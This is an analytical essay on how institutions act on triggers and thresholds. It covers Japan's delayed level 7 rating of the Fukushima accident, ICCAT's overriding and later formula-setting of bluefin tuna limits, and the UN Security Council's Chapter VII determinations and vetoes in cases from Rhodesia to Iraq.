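| 12 March | Extend the evacuation to 10 km, then 20 km, and rate Unit 1 at level 4 | |
| 15 March | Finish evacuating the 20 km zone | The head of the French regulator calls it level 6 |
| 16 March | | The United States tells its citizens to leave an 80 km zone |
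| 18 March | Rate Units 1, 2 and 3 at level 5 each | The IAEA's head, in Tokyo, asks for faster information |
| 22–23 March | | French and Austrian institutes publish release estimates |
| 25 March | Encourage people 20 to 30 km away to leave | |
| 11 April | Announce evacuations in places beyond 20 km | |
| 12 April | Rate the accident at level 7 | |

The first rating was based on an abnormal dose rate at the edge of the site, as the IAEA explained when Japan replaced it. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan raises accident severity level to 5 in nuclear crisis* (2011) reports that by 18 March the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), believed that three cores had partly melted and that radiation was still leaking. Core damage alone could justify a rating no higher than Level 5. A higher rating required an estimate of the release, which NISA didn't have.

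Foreign experts were more willing to guess. André-Claude Lacoste, who headed the French nuclear regulator, said on 15 March that the accident was clearly worse than Three Mile Island, though short of Chernobyl. He had little data that Japan lacked. The American advice a day later relied on computer simulations with assumed releases, when the head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission believed that the pool of used fuel at Unit 4 had boiled dry. It had not, so the more alarmed observers were not always better informed.

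Estimates made the following week had a firmer basis. France's radiation protection institute put the release up to 22 March at about a tenth of Chernobyl's, the same fraction Japan announced three weeks later. Austria's weather service used data from nuclear-test monitoring stations to calculate that roughly 100,000 TBq of iodine-131 had escaped per day at first. One day's release at that rate is twice the threshold for level 7.

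### When did the data support level 7?

Two Japanese bodies published estimates on 12 April of how much radioactive material had escaped. NISA based its estimate on an analysis of what had happened inside the reactors. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), a separate government panel, worked backwards from measurements of iodine and caesium in the environment. *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a statement from METI, the economy ministry that NISA belonged to, compares both estimates with Chernobyl. The last row of the table is the total divided by 50,000.

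| Release to the air, in TBq | NISA | NSC | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 6,100 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Caesium-137 as iodine-131 (× 40) | 240,000 | 480,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Total | 370,000 | 630,000 | 5,200,000 |
| Multiple of the level 7 threshold | 7 | 13 | 104 |

The two totals differ by a factor of 1.7, almost entirely because of caesium, but both make the accident a level 7. It would still have been a level 7 if NISA's figure had been seven times too high, or if only the iodine had been counted. A regulator could therefore have given the top rating with an estimate that was right only to within a factor of several.

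At their press conference, both bodies said that most of the release came in the first few days after 11 March (World Socialist Web Site, 2011). According to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, the NSC thought that the plant had emitted 10,000 TBq an hour for several hours. Five hours at that rate would be enough for level 7. Later reconstructions date the worst of the release over land to 15 March, so the accident had probably reached the top of the scale three days before Japan rated it a 5.

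Even if nobody knew this on 18 March, NISA could have done a rough calculation. A later NISA estimate of 160,000 TBq of iodine-131 was about 2 per cent of all the iodine-131 in the three reactors, according to NERIS (2012), a European platform on nuclear emergencies. On that basis, 50,000 TBq is about 0.6 per cent. The rating of 18 March was therefore right only if three partly melted, leaking reactors had kept in more than 99 per cent of their iodine. That can happen, as at Three Mile Island, where about half the core melted but almost no iodine escaped because the containment building held. But by 18 March explosions had torn open the buildings at Fukushima and workers had deliberately vented gas to relieve the pressure, so a provisional 6 would have been reasonable.

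By 23 March there was a good case for level 7. The French and Austrian figures were public, and that day the NSC published a map of likely doses based on its own back-calculation of the release. Japan's ignorance was therefore excusable for about a week after the worst day, but it could have given the rating some twenty days earlier than it did.

### Lost instruments, separate reactors and a captive regulator

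The inquiries that followed offer several explanations, and they don't all cover the same days.

The tsunami cut the power to the gauges in the control rooms. *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, describes how national plans left radiation monitoring after an accident to local governments. The disaster knocked out 23 of Fukushima prefecture's 24 monitoring posts. The system that should have sent plant data to the government's forecasters also failed. The local emergency headquarters was only five kilometres from the plant, and its staff had to move to the prefectural office, according to Japan's report to the IAEA. These problems explain the delay well for the first week but poorly for April.

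NISA had also rated each reactor separately. By the evening of 18 March, Fukushima Daiichi and the nearby Fukushima Daini plant had three level 5 ratings and four level 3 ratings between them. On 12 April NISA treated the accidents at Units 1, 2 and 3 as a single event, according to the IAEA. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* says that the new rating supplemented the earlier ones. Separate ratings alone can't have kept the rating below 7, because at least one of the three reactors must have released 123,000 or more of the 370,000 TBq, which is a level 7 on its own. They did make the outside measurements harder to use, because you can't tell which reactor released the caesium by measuring it in a field thirty kilometres away.

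The third explanation is that NISA lacked independence, since it sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission (NAIIC) concluded in July 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators and called the accident man-made. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the Director General's 2015 report, put more weight on a widespread assumption that Japanese plants were too safe for such an accident. Both findings are mainly about the years before the tsunami, and a regulator too close to its industry can still be slow for ordinary reasons. In its own June 2011 report, Japan admitted poor preparation for severe core damage and weak communication with the plant's operator, TEPCO, according to Kyodo News' *Japan says failed to act swiftly in nuclear crisis* (2011).

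There is more direct evidence of reluctance. The government's Investigation Committee set out to learn why officials and TEPCO had delayed and changed their announcements. Seiji Shiroya, a member of the NSC, told reporters in April that the early computer estimates had large margins of error, but also that an immediate level 7 rating could have set off a panic. In January 2020, members of the WHO's committee had a similar worry about how governments would react.

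TEPCO did much the same with the word "meltdown". In 2016 the company admitted that its manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 per cent of a core, and that it had enough data to declare one by 14 March 2011, though it did not do so until May. A panel that TEPCO appointed found that the company's president had told a colleague to avoid the word at a press conference.

### Did the late rating do harm?

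The slow rating didn't delay the main evacuation. The government ordered people out to 3, 10 and 20 kilometres because Unit 1 had lost its cooling, pressure was rising and several reactors were in danger at once. It issued all three orders before Japan had reported any rating to the IAEA, which says about 170,000 people were leaving the 20-kilometre zone by then. If officials had waited for a measured release before moving anybody, they would have acted far too late.

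The people who lost out lived further away, to the north-west, where rain and snow had brought down fallout well beyond 20 kilometres from the plant. On 30 March the IAEA reported that readings in the village of Iitate, about 40 kilometres from the plant, exceeded one of its criteria for evacuation, but it could only advise Japan to look into the matter. On 11 April the government announced that Iitate and several other places should evacuate over the following month, because people there could receive more than 20 millisieverts in a year, several times the dose from natural sources. Kyodo News' *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011) reported estimates of nearly 50 millisieverts in parts of the ring between 20 and 30 kilometres, where the government had told residents to stay indoors.

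The late rating probably didn't cause the late evacuation. More likely, both were late because officials were slow to turn measurements into decisions. An earlier rating of 7 might have put pressure on the government to consider areas outside its circular evacuation zone. It might also have led to a hasty, wider evacuation, which can kill people too. Dozens of patients from hospitals and care homes near the plant died during the evacuation or soon after it.

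The rating also confused the public when it finally came. The two-level increase came from new data on the release, not from a change at the plant, as Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) noted, but it looked like a sudden turn for the worse. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan had to explain in *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) that nothing had changed. The scale added to the confusion by stopping at 7. If its tenfold steps continued upwards, Chernobyl would be a 9, and Fukushima would be a 7 on NISA's estimate or an 8 on the NSC's.

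Japan promised a final rating once experts had established the causes, but *International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)*, a Ministry of the Environment slide from years later, still describes the rating of 7 as provisional.

### What the Action Plan changed

In September 2011 the IAEA's member states adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. Its most relevant change expanded the agency's role in emergencies. In March 2011 Yukiya Amano, then Director General, had described that role as passing on verified official information and coordinating any help Japan requested. Under the plan, the agency would also publish its own analysis and a forecast of how an accident might develop. With that rule in place, the IAEA could have said in mid-March that a release above level 6 was likely, without waiting for NISA.

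The plan also called for a review of how INES works as a communication tool. The agency has since issued further guidance, but the thresholds are the same. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a page by Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, still lists the 2008 manual as current. The country where the accident happens still rates it, and the agency's forecasts depend largely on what that country chooses to share.

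Governments did not change the binding rules, including the notification convention. Amano had proposed that IAEA experts inspect randomly chosen reactors around the world, but the plan kept such reviews voluntary. Switzerland tried to strengthen a separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the parties adopted only a non-binding declaration.

Japan itself went further, abolishing NISA in September 2012 and setting up a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. When TEPCO found in August 2013 that about 300 tonnes of highly contaminated water had leaked from a tank at the plant, the new authority raised the leak's rating from level 1 to level 3 within nine days. The IAEA then suggested that Japan explain to the public why it had rated this leak but not earlier ones.

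## What happened when tuna-fishing states overrode their scientists?

In 2006 scientists advised the governments that fish for bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean to limit the catch to about 15,000 tonnes a year. The governments set a limit of 29,500 tonnes for 2007, and their boats caught about 61,000. They had a clear figure from their scientists, unlike Japan's nuclear regulator, which could say in March 2011 that it had no estimate of the radioactive release. The governments lowered the limit to the advised level only in 2009, when other countries were threatening to ban trade in the fish. The stock has since recovered.

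### Who advises and who decides

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) has more than fifty members. Their scientists, many of whom work for government laboratories, meet as the Standing Committee on Research and Statistics (SCRS) to estimate the size of each stock and advise on catches. The member governments meet each November to set a total allowable catch and divide it into national quotas, nearly always by consensus.

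Under ICCAT's convention, members can opt out of a new limit by objecting in time. Otherwise, the limit binds them six months after the commission notifies them of it. A lone objector has to repeat its objection within a further 60 days, or the objection lapses. If most members object, the limit binds nobody.

Turkey used this right to object to its bluefin quota for 2007 to 2010, according to a footnote in ICCAT (2009). Its allocated share rose from 3.1 per cent of the total for 2010 to 4.2 per cent in the next division of the catch, while Algeria's fell from 5.1 to 1.1 per cent. The objection may not have caused the increase, but a state that can lawfully ignore its quota is in a strong position to ask for a larger one.

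Fishing states have a reason to override good advice even when they believe it. Suppose each tonne of tuna left in the sea lets the fleets catch two more tonnes later. A state with 8 per cent of the quota that gives up 1,000 tonnes alone gets back 8 per cent of 2,000 tonnes, or 160. If every state cuts in proportion, the same state gets back 2,000. A state therefore gains from restraint only if the others join in, and under ICCAT's rules any of them can object.

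### Twice the advice, four times the catch

The table compares the advice, the limit and the catch for eastern bluefin, in tonnes. The 2007 catch is the scientists' estimate, and the catches from 2009 onwards are the figures governments reported.

| Year | Advised catch | Agreed limit | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 15,000 | 29,500 | About 61,000 |
| 2008 | About 15,000 | 28,500 | Roughly 24,000 to 34,000 |
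| 2009 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 22,000 | About 20,000 |
| 2010 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 13,500 | About 11,000 |
| 2011 | Up to 13,500 | 12,900 | About 10,000 |
| 2012 | Up to 13,500 | 12,900 | About 11,000 |

In 2007 the fleets caught 46,000 tonnes more than the scientists had advised. Governments had voted for a limit 14,500 tonnes above the advice, and the fleets exceeded that limit by 31,500 tonnes, more than two thirds of the total excess. If ICCAT had adopted the advice in full that year without improving enforcement, the boats might have caught almost as much.

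ICCAT had tried to limit catches before. In 1994, according to a conference document of CITES, the wildlife-trade convention, it told members not to exceed their 1993 or 1994 catch, whichever was higher, and then to cut that catch by a quarter by the end of 1998. A limit based on past catches rewards governments for reporting large ones.

By 2007 other governments were complaining, and ICCAT commissioned an independent review of its own performance. The three reviewers included Glenn Hurry, the head of Australia's fisheries authority, according to an account on the UN website. They reported in September 2008 that the management of bluefin was widely regarded as "an international disgrace", in a passage reproduced by the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau (2008). AFP's *Experts call for halt to bluefin tuna fishing in Mediterranean* (2008) reported their main recommendation, to suspend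 all fishing for eastern bluefin at once until the countries involved agreed to obey ICCAT's rules.

ICCAT's members met two months later and set a limit of 22,000 tonnes for 2009, a quarter less than the 29,500 tonnes of two years earlier. IUCN (2008), the international conservation union, pointed out that the new limit was almost 50 per cent above the recommended level. The members had therefore rejected the advice of both their scientists and their reviewers.

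### The trade ban that failed

In October 2009 Monaco proposed listing Atlantic bluefin on Appendix I of CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora. The listing would have banned international commercial trade in the fish. Since Japan bought most of the Mediterranean catch, the ban would have removed the main reason for catching so many.

The scientific case was strong. Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), an American foundation that campaigned for a halt, reported that a 2008 assessment put the eastern spawning stock in 2007 at 74.2 per cent below its 1955 level. ICCAT's scientists also judged that the stock was below 15 per cent of its size before fishing began, low enough to qualify for a listing, according to a campaigners' release on Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

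The same release described ICCAT's members as desperate to head off the ban by setting new limits. In November 2009, a month after Monaco's proposal, they cut the 2010 limit from a planned 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. It was the first limit in years to fall within the range scientists had recommended. NOAA (2009), the American government's ocean agency, called the deal "a marked improvement" but not enough to guarantee the long-term future of the fish.

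CITES members voted in Doha in March 2010. Monaco's proposal needed a two-thirds majority and lost by 68 to 20, with 30 abstentions. A European version that would have delayed the ban also lost. Japan led the opposition and had said it would use its right to enter a reservation, which would have let it keep buying from any country that did the same.

ICCAT lowered the limit again in November 2010, to 12,900 tonnes, even though the proposed trade ban had failed, which suggests that fear of a ban was not the only reason for the 2009 cut. But the threat had not disappeared, because Monaco or another country could have proposed a ban again at the next CITES conference, in 2013. The members had also promised in 2009 to base a new three-year plan on the scientists' advice, and breaking that promise within a year would have strengthened the case for a ban. The threat probably mattered most for the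 first cut, since the members had ignored alarming assessments before.

### A suspension clause that never fired

The 2009 deal also contained a trigger. Paragraph 4 of Recommendation 09-06 required the commission to close every eastern bluefin fishery in 2011 if the scientists' assessment found "a serious threat of fishery collapse". Recommendation 10-04 (ICCAT 2010) kept the clause but replaced the date with "the following year". After a suspension, the members would have had to step up research so the scientists could recommend how to resume fishing.

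ICCAT has never used the clause. The scientists reassessed the stock in 2010 and found that annual catches of up to 13,500 tonnes gave it about a 60 per cent chance of recovering by 2022. This was not a finding of collapse, and the members set the limit just below 13,500 tonnes. Later assessments found that the stock was growing.

The wording made a suspension unlikely in any case. Neither recommendation defined a "serious threat". A July 2009 draft of Monaco's proposal, which the Danish parliament (Folketinget) published as *Thunnus thynnus Appendix I listing proposal* (2009), had already found a high risk that both the fishery and the stock would collapse. By that assessment, the condition was already met when the members wrote it. But only an assessment by the SCRS could trigger the clause, which provided no lesser measure for a smaller threat. The scientists would have had to make a finding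 that closed the whole fishery, in many cases putting their own countries' boats out of work.

The clause was also slow. Under the 2010 plan, the scientists would assess the stock in 2012 and every three years after that. If the stock had started to collapse just after the 2012 assessment, the scientists would have detected this in 2015 and the suspension would have begun in 2016. The governments would also have had to adopt the suspension themselves, and a member could probably have objected to it, as to any other measure.

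A less famous paragraph of the 2010 plan was better designed than the suspension clause. It required each member to submit plans for fishing, inspection and shrinking its fleet. For 2012 and 2013, a member could not fish for bluefin at all unless the commission had endorsed its plans. The burden of proof was on the state that wanted to fish, so delay or disagreement would have kept its boats in port, whereas under the suspension clause they kept everyone fishing.

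### Why the stock recovered

By 2014 the scientists advised that ICCAT could keep the limit or raise it moderately and gradually without undermining the recovery (ICCAT, 2014). The limit then rose in steps to 36,000 tonnes by 2020. IUCN, which had warned in 2008 of commercial extinction, moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern" in 2021.

The stock fared much better than several people had expected, and with hindsight it did not need the immediate suspension of fishing that Pew Charitable Trusts called for in October 2010. The draft listing proposal had cited a 2009 study by MacKenzie and colleagues, which projected that the population would probably fall to record lows within a few years even under a near-complete ban on fishing. After the 2010 meeting, Pew (2010) called the refusal to protect the fish "inexcusable". The outcome doesn't vindicate the governments of 2007, because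 the fish would have had little chance to recover if the fleet had kept taking 61,000 tonnes a year.

Lower catch limits only partly explain the recovery. The 2010 plan also targeted catches above the limit, which had made up most of the 2007 excess. It allowed purse seiners, the ships that net whole shoals at once, to fish for only one month a year. It banned spotter planes and most catches of fish under 30 kilograms. Members had to remove three quarters of their excess fishing capacity by 2011 and all of it by 2013. States that overfished had to give up the same tonnage later, such as the 4,020 tonnes the European Union gave up over four years for its overfishing in 2007. Some strong generations of young fish also helped, though nobody can say exactly how much of the recovery was due to this luck.

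A second independent review, in 2016, found that ICCAT's management had improved, especially for eastern bluefin, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016). The reviewers were newly concerned about bigeye tuna.

### A formula in place of a vote

In 2022 ICCAT's members agreed to calculate bluefin catch limits with a formula. ICCAT (2022) acknowledges that the commission "often had difficulties" setting limits from scientific advice, and that the scientists had trouble giving firm advice from poor data. NOAA Fisheries describes such a management procedure as a framework for action that everyone agrees to beforehand. The members argue about the rule once, before anybody knows whether it will raise or lower the limit.

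The formula for eastern bluefin uses five indices of how many fish there are, including counts of tuna from aircraft, surveys of larvae in the Mediterranean, and the catch rates of Moroccan and Portuguese traps and of Japanese longline boats. The scientists scale each index so that its average over some recent years is 1. They then take a weighted average of the indices, giving more weight to the less erratic ones, and average the result over three years so that one odd season can't change the catch limit much.

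The limit follows from this combined index in four steps. Suppose the present limit is 40,000 tonnes and the formula allows 40,000 tonnes when the index is 1.

1. Multiply 40,000 by the index. If the index is below 1, multiply by its square instead, so that the fleets take a smaller share of a depleted stock.
2. Divide the result by the present limit.
3. Take the square root of that ratio, which softens every change.
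4. Allow a rise of at most 20 per cent or a cut of at most 35 per cent, and ignore any change under 1,000 tonnes.

| Index | Step 1, in tonnes | Step 2 | Step 3 | New limit, in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 57,600 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 48,000 |
| 1.02 | 40,800 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 40,000, because the change is too small |
| 0.80 | 25,600 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 32,000 |
| 0.60 | 14,400 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 26,000, because of the 35 per cent cap |

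The real formula also multiplies the index by a factor that rises on a fixed schedule, from 1.235 for 2023 to 2.051 from 2027 onwards, so the limit can go up even if the number of fish stays the same.

Before the members adopted the rule, the scientists tested it on 48 models of how the two bluefin stocks might behave, running 48 simulations of each over 30 years. The members wanted at least a 60 per cent chance that each stock would end up healthy, and at most a 15 per cent chance that it would ever fall below a danger level after the first ten years.

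The caps give fishing companies stability, but they also slow the response to a sudden shortage of fish. The scientists run the formula every three years. If the fish suddenly became scarce, three maximum cuts in a row would take the present eastern limit from about 48,400 tonnes to 31,500, then 20,500, then 13,300, so the limit would not return to roughly its 2010 level until 2035. In an emergency, the commission can set a different limit if the scientists, who check every year, find "exceptional circumstances" that the tests did not cover. Governments can't lawfully do this without a scientific finding, which is the main protection against their overriding the scientists as they did in 2006. They still have to adopt the formula's result at a meeting, however, and they keep the right to object.

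The formula has set the eastern limit twice. The first time, the limit rose from 36,000 tonnes in 2022 to 40,570 in 2023, according to the southern bluefin commission, which sent an observer (CCSBT 2023). For 2026 to 2028 it is 48,403 tonnes, up 19.3 per cent, and the western Atlantic limit is 3,081.6 tonnes, up 13 per cent. The new eastern limit implies that the formula produced about 57,700 tonnes before the square root reduced the increase. That limit is far above the 2007 limit of 29,500 tonnes, which was twice what the scientists advised then.

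Even so, ICCAT (2025) describes "long and intense discussions" before the members agreed on these limits. The formula sets the total catch, but the members still have to negotiate their shares. Europêche, the European fishing industry's lobby, complained in *ICCAT* that the 2025 meeting spent nearly all its time on bluefin and neglected everything else. World Fishing's *ICCAT boosts EU bluefin tuna quota* (2025) reports that the European Union's quota rose by 3,661 tonnes to 25,164. Its share of the total slipped from 53 to 52 per cent, but a government can accept a smaller share much more easily when its tonnage is rising.

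### How typical was bluefin?

Governments often set catch limits above scientific advice, though rarely by as much as they did for bluefin. ICCAT's bluefin limit for 2007 was 97 per cent above the advice. *Fisheries mismanagement* (O'Leary et al., 2011) found that European ministers exceeded the advice in 68 per cent of their decisions from 1987 to 2011, by a third on average. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans et al., 2016) found that about seven in ten European limits from 2001 to 2015 were above the advice, and the average excess was 20 per cent.

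Neither study counts illegal catches, so they measure only the governments' part of the problem. Both also assume the scientific advice is right, although it can be too cautious. A minister who exceeds it by 5 per cent to save a port's fleet from bankruptcy is not obviously wrong, but exceeding it by a fifth year after year is harder to defend.

European ministers have since improved. In December 2025 they set 81 per cent of their 2026 limits in the Atlantic and the waters between Denmark and Sweden at sustainable levels, according to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree on fishing opportunities for 2026* (2025). The figure isn't directly comparable with the studies' seven in ten, since a limit can differ from the advice and still be sustainable. In the Mediterranean, the ministers reached a compromise that the Commission refused to support.

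ICCAT has also used a formula for northern albacore since 2017 and adopted another for northern swordfish in 2024 (ICCAT, 2024). In November 2026 the members raised the albacore limit from 47,251 to 50,000 tonnes, the most that its management plan allows (Orain, *Eusko Jaurlaritzak positibotzat jo du ICCATek adostutako hegaluzearen eta atun mojaren kuoten*, 2026). Yellowfin tuna catches, however, have exceeded their limit for the past 12 years, and at the same meeting the members again failed to agree on national shares (Bylett, *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*, 2026). Without those shares, no government is responsible for the excess.

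In September 2026, after ten years of research and mediation, the commission for the eastern Pacific adopted a long-term strategy for Pacific bluefin that cuts catches automatically if the stock declines again, but its members could not agree on a comparable rule for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack (De Augustinis, 2026, *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree to*). Pacific bluefin had fallen to 2.6 per cent of its historic population a decade earlier. The stock had largely rebuilt by the time governments accepted the rule, and the strategy allowed them to catch slightly more straight away.

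Atlantic bluefin also recovered before ICCAT adopted its catch formula. Governments find it easy to accept a rule when they expect it to raise their catches, and the Atlantic formulas for bluefin and albacore have so far produced only increases, except for the western bluefin limit, which stayed at 2,726 tonnes in 2022. No government has yet had to impose a large cut on its fleet, such as a third of its catch, because of one of these formulas.

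## What happens when one state can veto the trigger?

Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a measure and block it for everyone, whereas a state that objects to a tuna quota exempts only itself. The Council has the strongest trigger of any regime described so far because it can give orders that bind every UN member, while the WHO's Director-General can only advise governments.

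### From a finding to an order

The trigger is in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. Under Article 39, the Security Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". If it finds one, it can order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, flights or diplomatic relations. If it considers these inadequate, it can use force under Article 42. Under Article 25, all members agree to carry out its decisions.

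In practice, governments have to apply the sanctions that the Council orders, but they do not have to send soldiers. The drafters expected governments to sign agreements putting troops at the Council's disposal, but no government ever did, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*. The Council therefore authorises willing states to fight.

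Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against. An abstention by a permanent member doesn't block a decision. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it is acting under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore vote on whether its own invasion is an act of aggression.

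### A condition with no fixed meaning

The Charter does not define the three terms in Article 39. A commentator in The National (2026) points out that the drafters were thinking of one state attacking another. They left the terms open so that the Council could respond to crises they had not foreseen. Until 1990 the Council ordered mandatory sanctions only twice, and neither case was a classic attack.

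In November 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence to avoid majority rule. At Britain's request, the UN Security Council found a threat to the peace and in December 1966 ordered its first mandatory sanctions. Opponents objected that Rhodesia was not about to attack anyone. Britain limited how far the Council could go, vetoing seven drafts on Rhodesia between 1963 and 1973, according to the list in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*.

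The second case was South Africa. On 31 October 1977 Britain, France and the United States vetoed three drafts that went further than they wanted. Four days later the Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo. It identified the threat as South Africa's acquisition of weapons, not apartheid itself. That wording suited the three Western powers because it called only for an arms embargo, while a finding that apartheid was the threat would have invited a ban on trade.

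The Council stretched the condition further in the case of Libya. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Britain and the United States accused two Libyans and demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya replied that a 1971 treaty on the sabotage of aircraft let it try its own citizens, and in March 1992 it took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. On 31 March, three days after the court's hearings ended, the Council determined that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism and to respond fully to the Council's earlier requests was a threat to the peace. The bombing was more than three years old, so the threat consisted largely of Libya's refusal to do what the Council had asked. The Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya. The court then refused to protect Libya, because duties under the Charter override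 those in other treaties.

In September 2014, six weeks after the WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa, the UN Security Council determined in Resolution 2177 that the extent of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. About 130 states co-sponsored the resolution. But the Council did not invoke Chapter VII. It only called on governments to send help and lift general travel restrictions, so a government could keep its travel ban without breaking an order.

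Ebola had killed about 2,600 people when the UN Security Council called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security in September 2014. COVID-19 had killed half a million by 1 July 2020, when the Council adopted a resolution finding only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace. That resolution had taken months because China and the United States disagreed about whether to mention the WHO.

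In 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend its nuclear programme, and later imposed sanctions, without an explicit determination under Article 39. The legal chapter *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* treats this as an exception and argues that the Council should always make the determination first.

### Who can tell the Council it is wrong?

In 1993 the Council used Chapter VII to create a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, the first person to stand trial there, argued that the Council had no power to set up a court. The trial judges declined to consider this argument. They held that deciding whether a threat to the peace existed was a political matter that courts could not review, according to *Chapter VII. Decisions and Advisory Opinions of International Tribunals*.

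The appeals judges disagreed in October 1995. In their decision, reproduced in Open Casebook's *History & Sources*, they held that they could examine whether the Council had lawfully created the tribunal, but only to establish whether it could try Tadić. They also held that the Council is not above the law, and that its findings under Article 39 must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. They did not have to define those limits, because Yugoslavia was at war and the condition was met on any reading. They left the choice of measures almost entirely to the Council and rejected Tadić's challenge.

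The Security Council's discretion has limits in principle, but no court regularly applies them. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that it has no power of judicial review over the decisions of UN bodies. The Yugoslavia tribunal could consider the question in 1995 only because a defendant before it had raised it.

Failing to find a threat that plainly exists is even harder to challenge than finding one that doesn't. Đipalo argues in *The Security Council's Non-Determination of a Threat to the Peace* that Article 39 obliges the Council to determine that a threat exists when there is one, so the Council broke international law by not finding a threat in Iraq in 2014. The word "shall" in Article 39 gives this some support. But the argument depends on someone having the authority to declare that a threat existed when the Council did not, and the Charter gives nobody that authority.

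### Rwanda, where nobody cast a veto

On 7 April 1994 extremists in Rwanda's army and government began killing members of the Tutsi minority and Hutu who opposed the extremists. They murdered about 800,000 people in a hundred days. The UN had some 2,500 peacekeepers in the country. After soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers and Belgium withdrew the rest of its contingent, the Security Council voted on 21 April to cut the force to about 270.

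During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, governments that could have acted avoided finding that it was genocide, and no permanent member of the Security Council used its veto. Genocide is not one of the conditions in Article 39 of the UN Charter, but states that have joined the 1948 Genocide Convention undertake to prevent it. A US Defense Department paper of 1 May warned that a finding of genocide could commit the US government to "do something", and for weeks American spokespeople spoke of "acts of genocide" to avoid saying "genocide". The Rwandan government also held one of the Council's ten elected seats that year.

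The UN Security Council found a threat to the peace in Rwanda on 17 May 1994, forty days after the killing began, and approved 5,500 troops. In late July the mission still had only about 550, because no state was obliged to send any.

### Syria and Ukraine

The Syrian government began shooting protesters in 2011, and the country fell into civil war. Russia, the government's ally, vetoed 18 drafts on Syria between October 2011 and July 2023, and China joined ten of those vetoes. The dates in the table come from the Dag Hammarskjöld Library, and *Russia's 12 UN vetoes on Syria* describes the drafts up to April 2018.

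| Subject of the draft | Years | Russian vetoes | Joined by China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning the government or threatening sanctions | 2011–2012 | 3 | 3 |
| Sending the case to the International Criminal Court | 2014 | 1 | 1 |
| Ceasefires | 2016, 2019 | 3 | 2 |
| Chemical weapons | 2017–2018 | 6 | 1 |
| Aid deliveries across Syria's borders | 2019–2023 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | 18 | 10 |

Four of the vetoes on chemical weapons blocked investigations into who had used the weapons, so Russia prevented the Council from collecting evidence as well as from acting on it.

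In September 2013, a month after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, the UN Security Council unanimously ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons and decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if anyone in the country used them again. This was much like the if-then commitments that AI companies have adopted. In 2016 investigators from the UN and the chemical weapons watchdog concluded that Syrian government forces had carried out three attacks with chlorine. The condition was met, but the measures still needed a new vote. In February 2017 nine members voted for sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed them.

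Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day it vetoed a draft resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal. Eleven members voted for the draft, while China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII in the hope that China would not vote against the draft. Russia's ambassador, who was chairing the Council that month, cast the only negative vote.

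Eleven Security Council members then used a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed, to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote. On 2 March the Assembly deplored Russia's aggression by 141 votes to five. Its resolution did not oblige any state to act, though many governments imposed their own sanctions, some before the vote.

### Acting on an old vote

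States that expect to lose a vote can also claim that they don't need one. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive it out and restore peace in the area. The 1991 ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously found, in Resolution 1441, that Iraq was in "material breach" of those terms. It gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply and recalled its warnings of "serious consequences". If inspectors reported a further breach, the Council would meet "to consider the situation".

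The resolution did not specify whether the Council would then have to vote. Right after its adoption, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, told the other members that it contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force. China, France and Russia recorded the same understanding in a joint statement.

In early 2003 Britain, Spain and the United States asked the Council for a second resolution. France said it would vote against the resolution, and the sponsors could not count on nine votes anyway. They gave up on the resolution on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, argued publicly that the 1990 authorisation had been dormant since the ceasefire and that Iraq's breach had revived it. In confidential advice ten days earlier, he had called a second resolution the safest legal course, while accepting that a reasonable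 case could be made without one.

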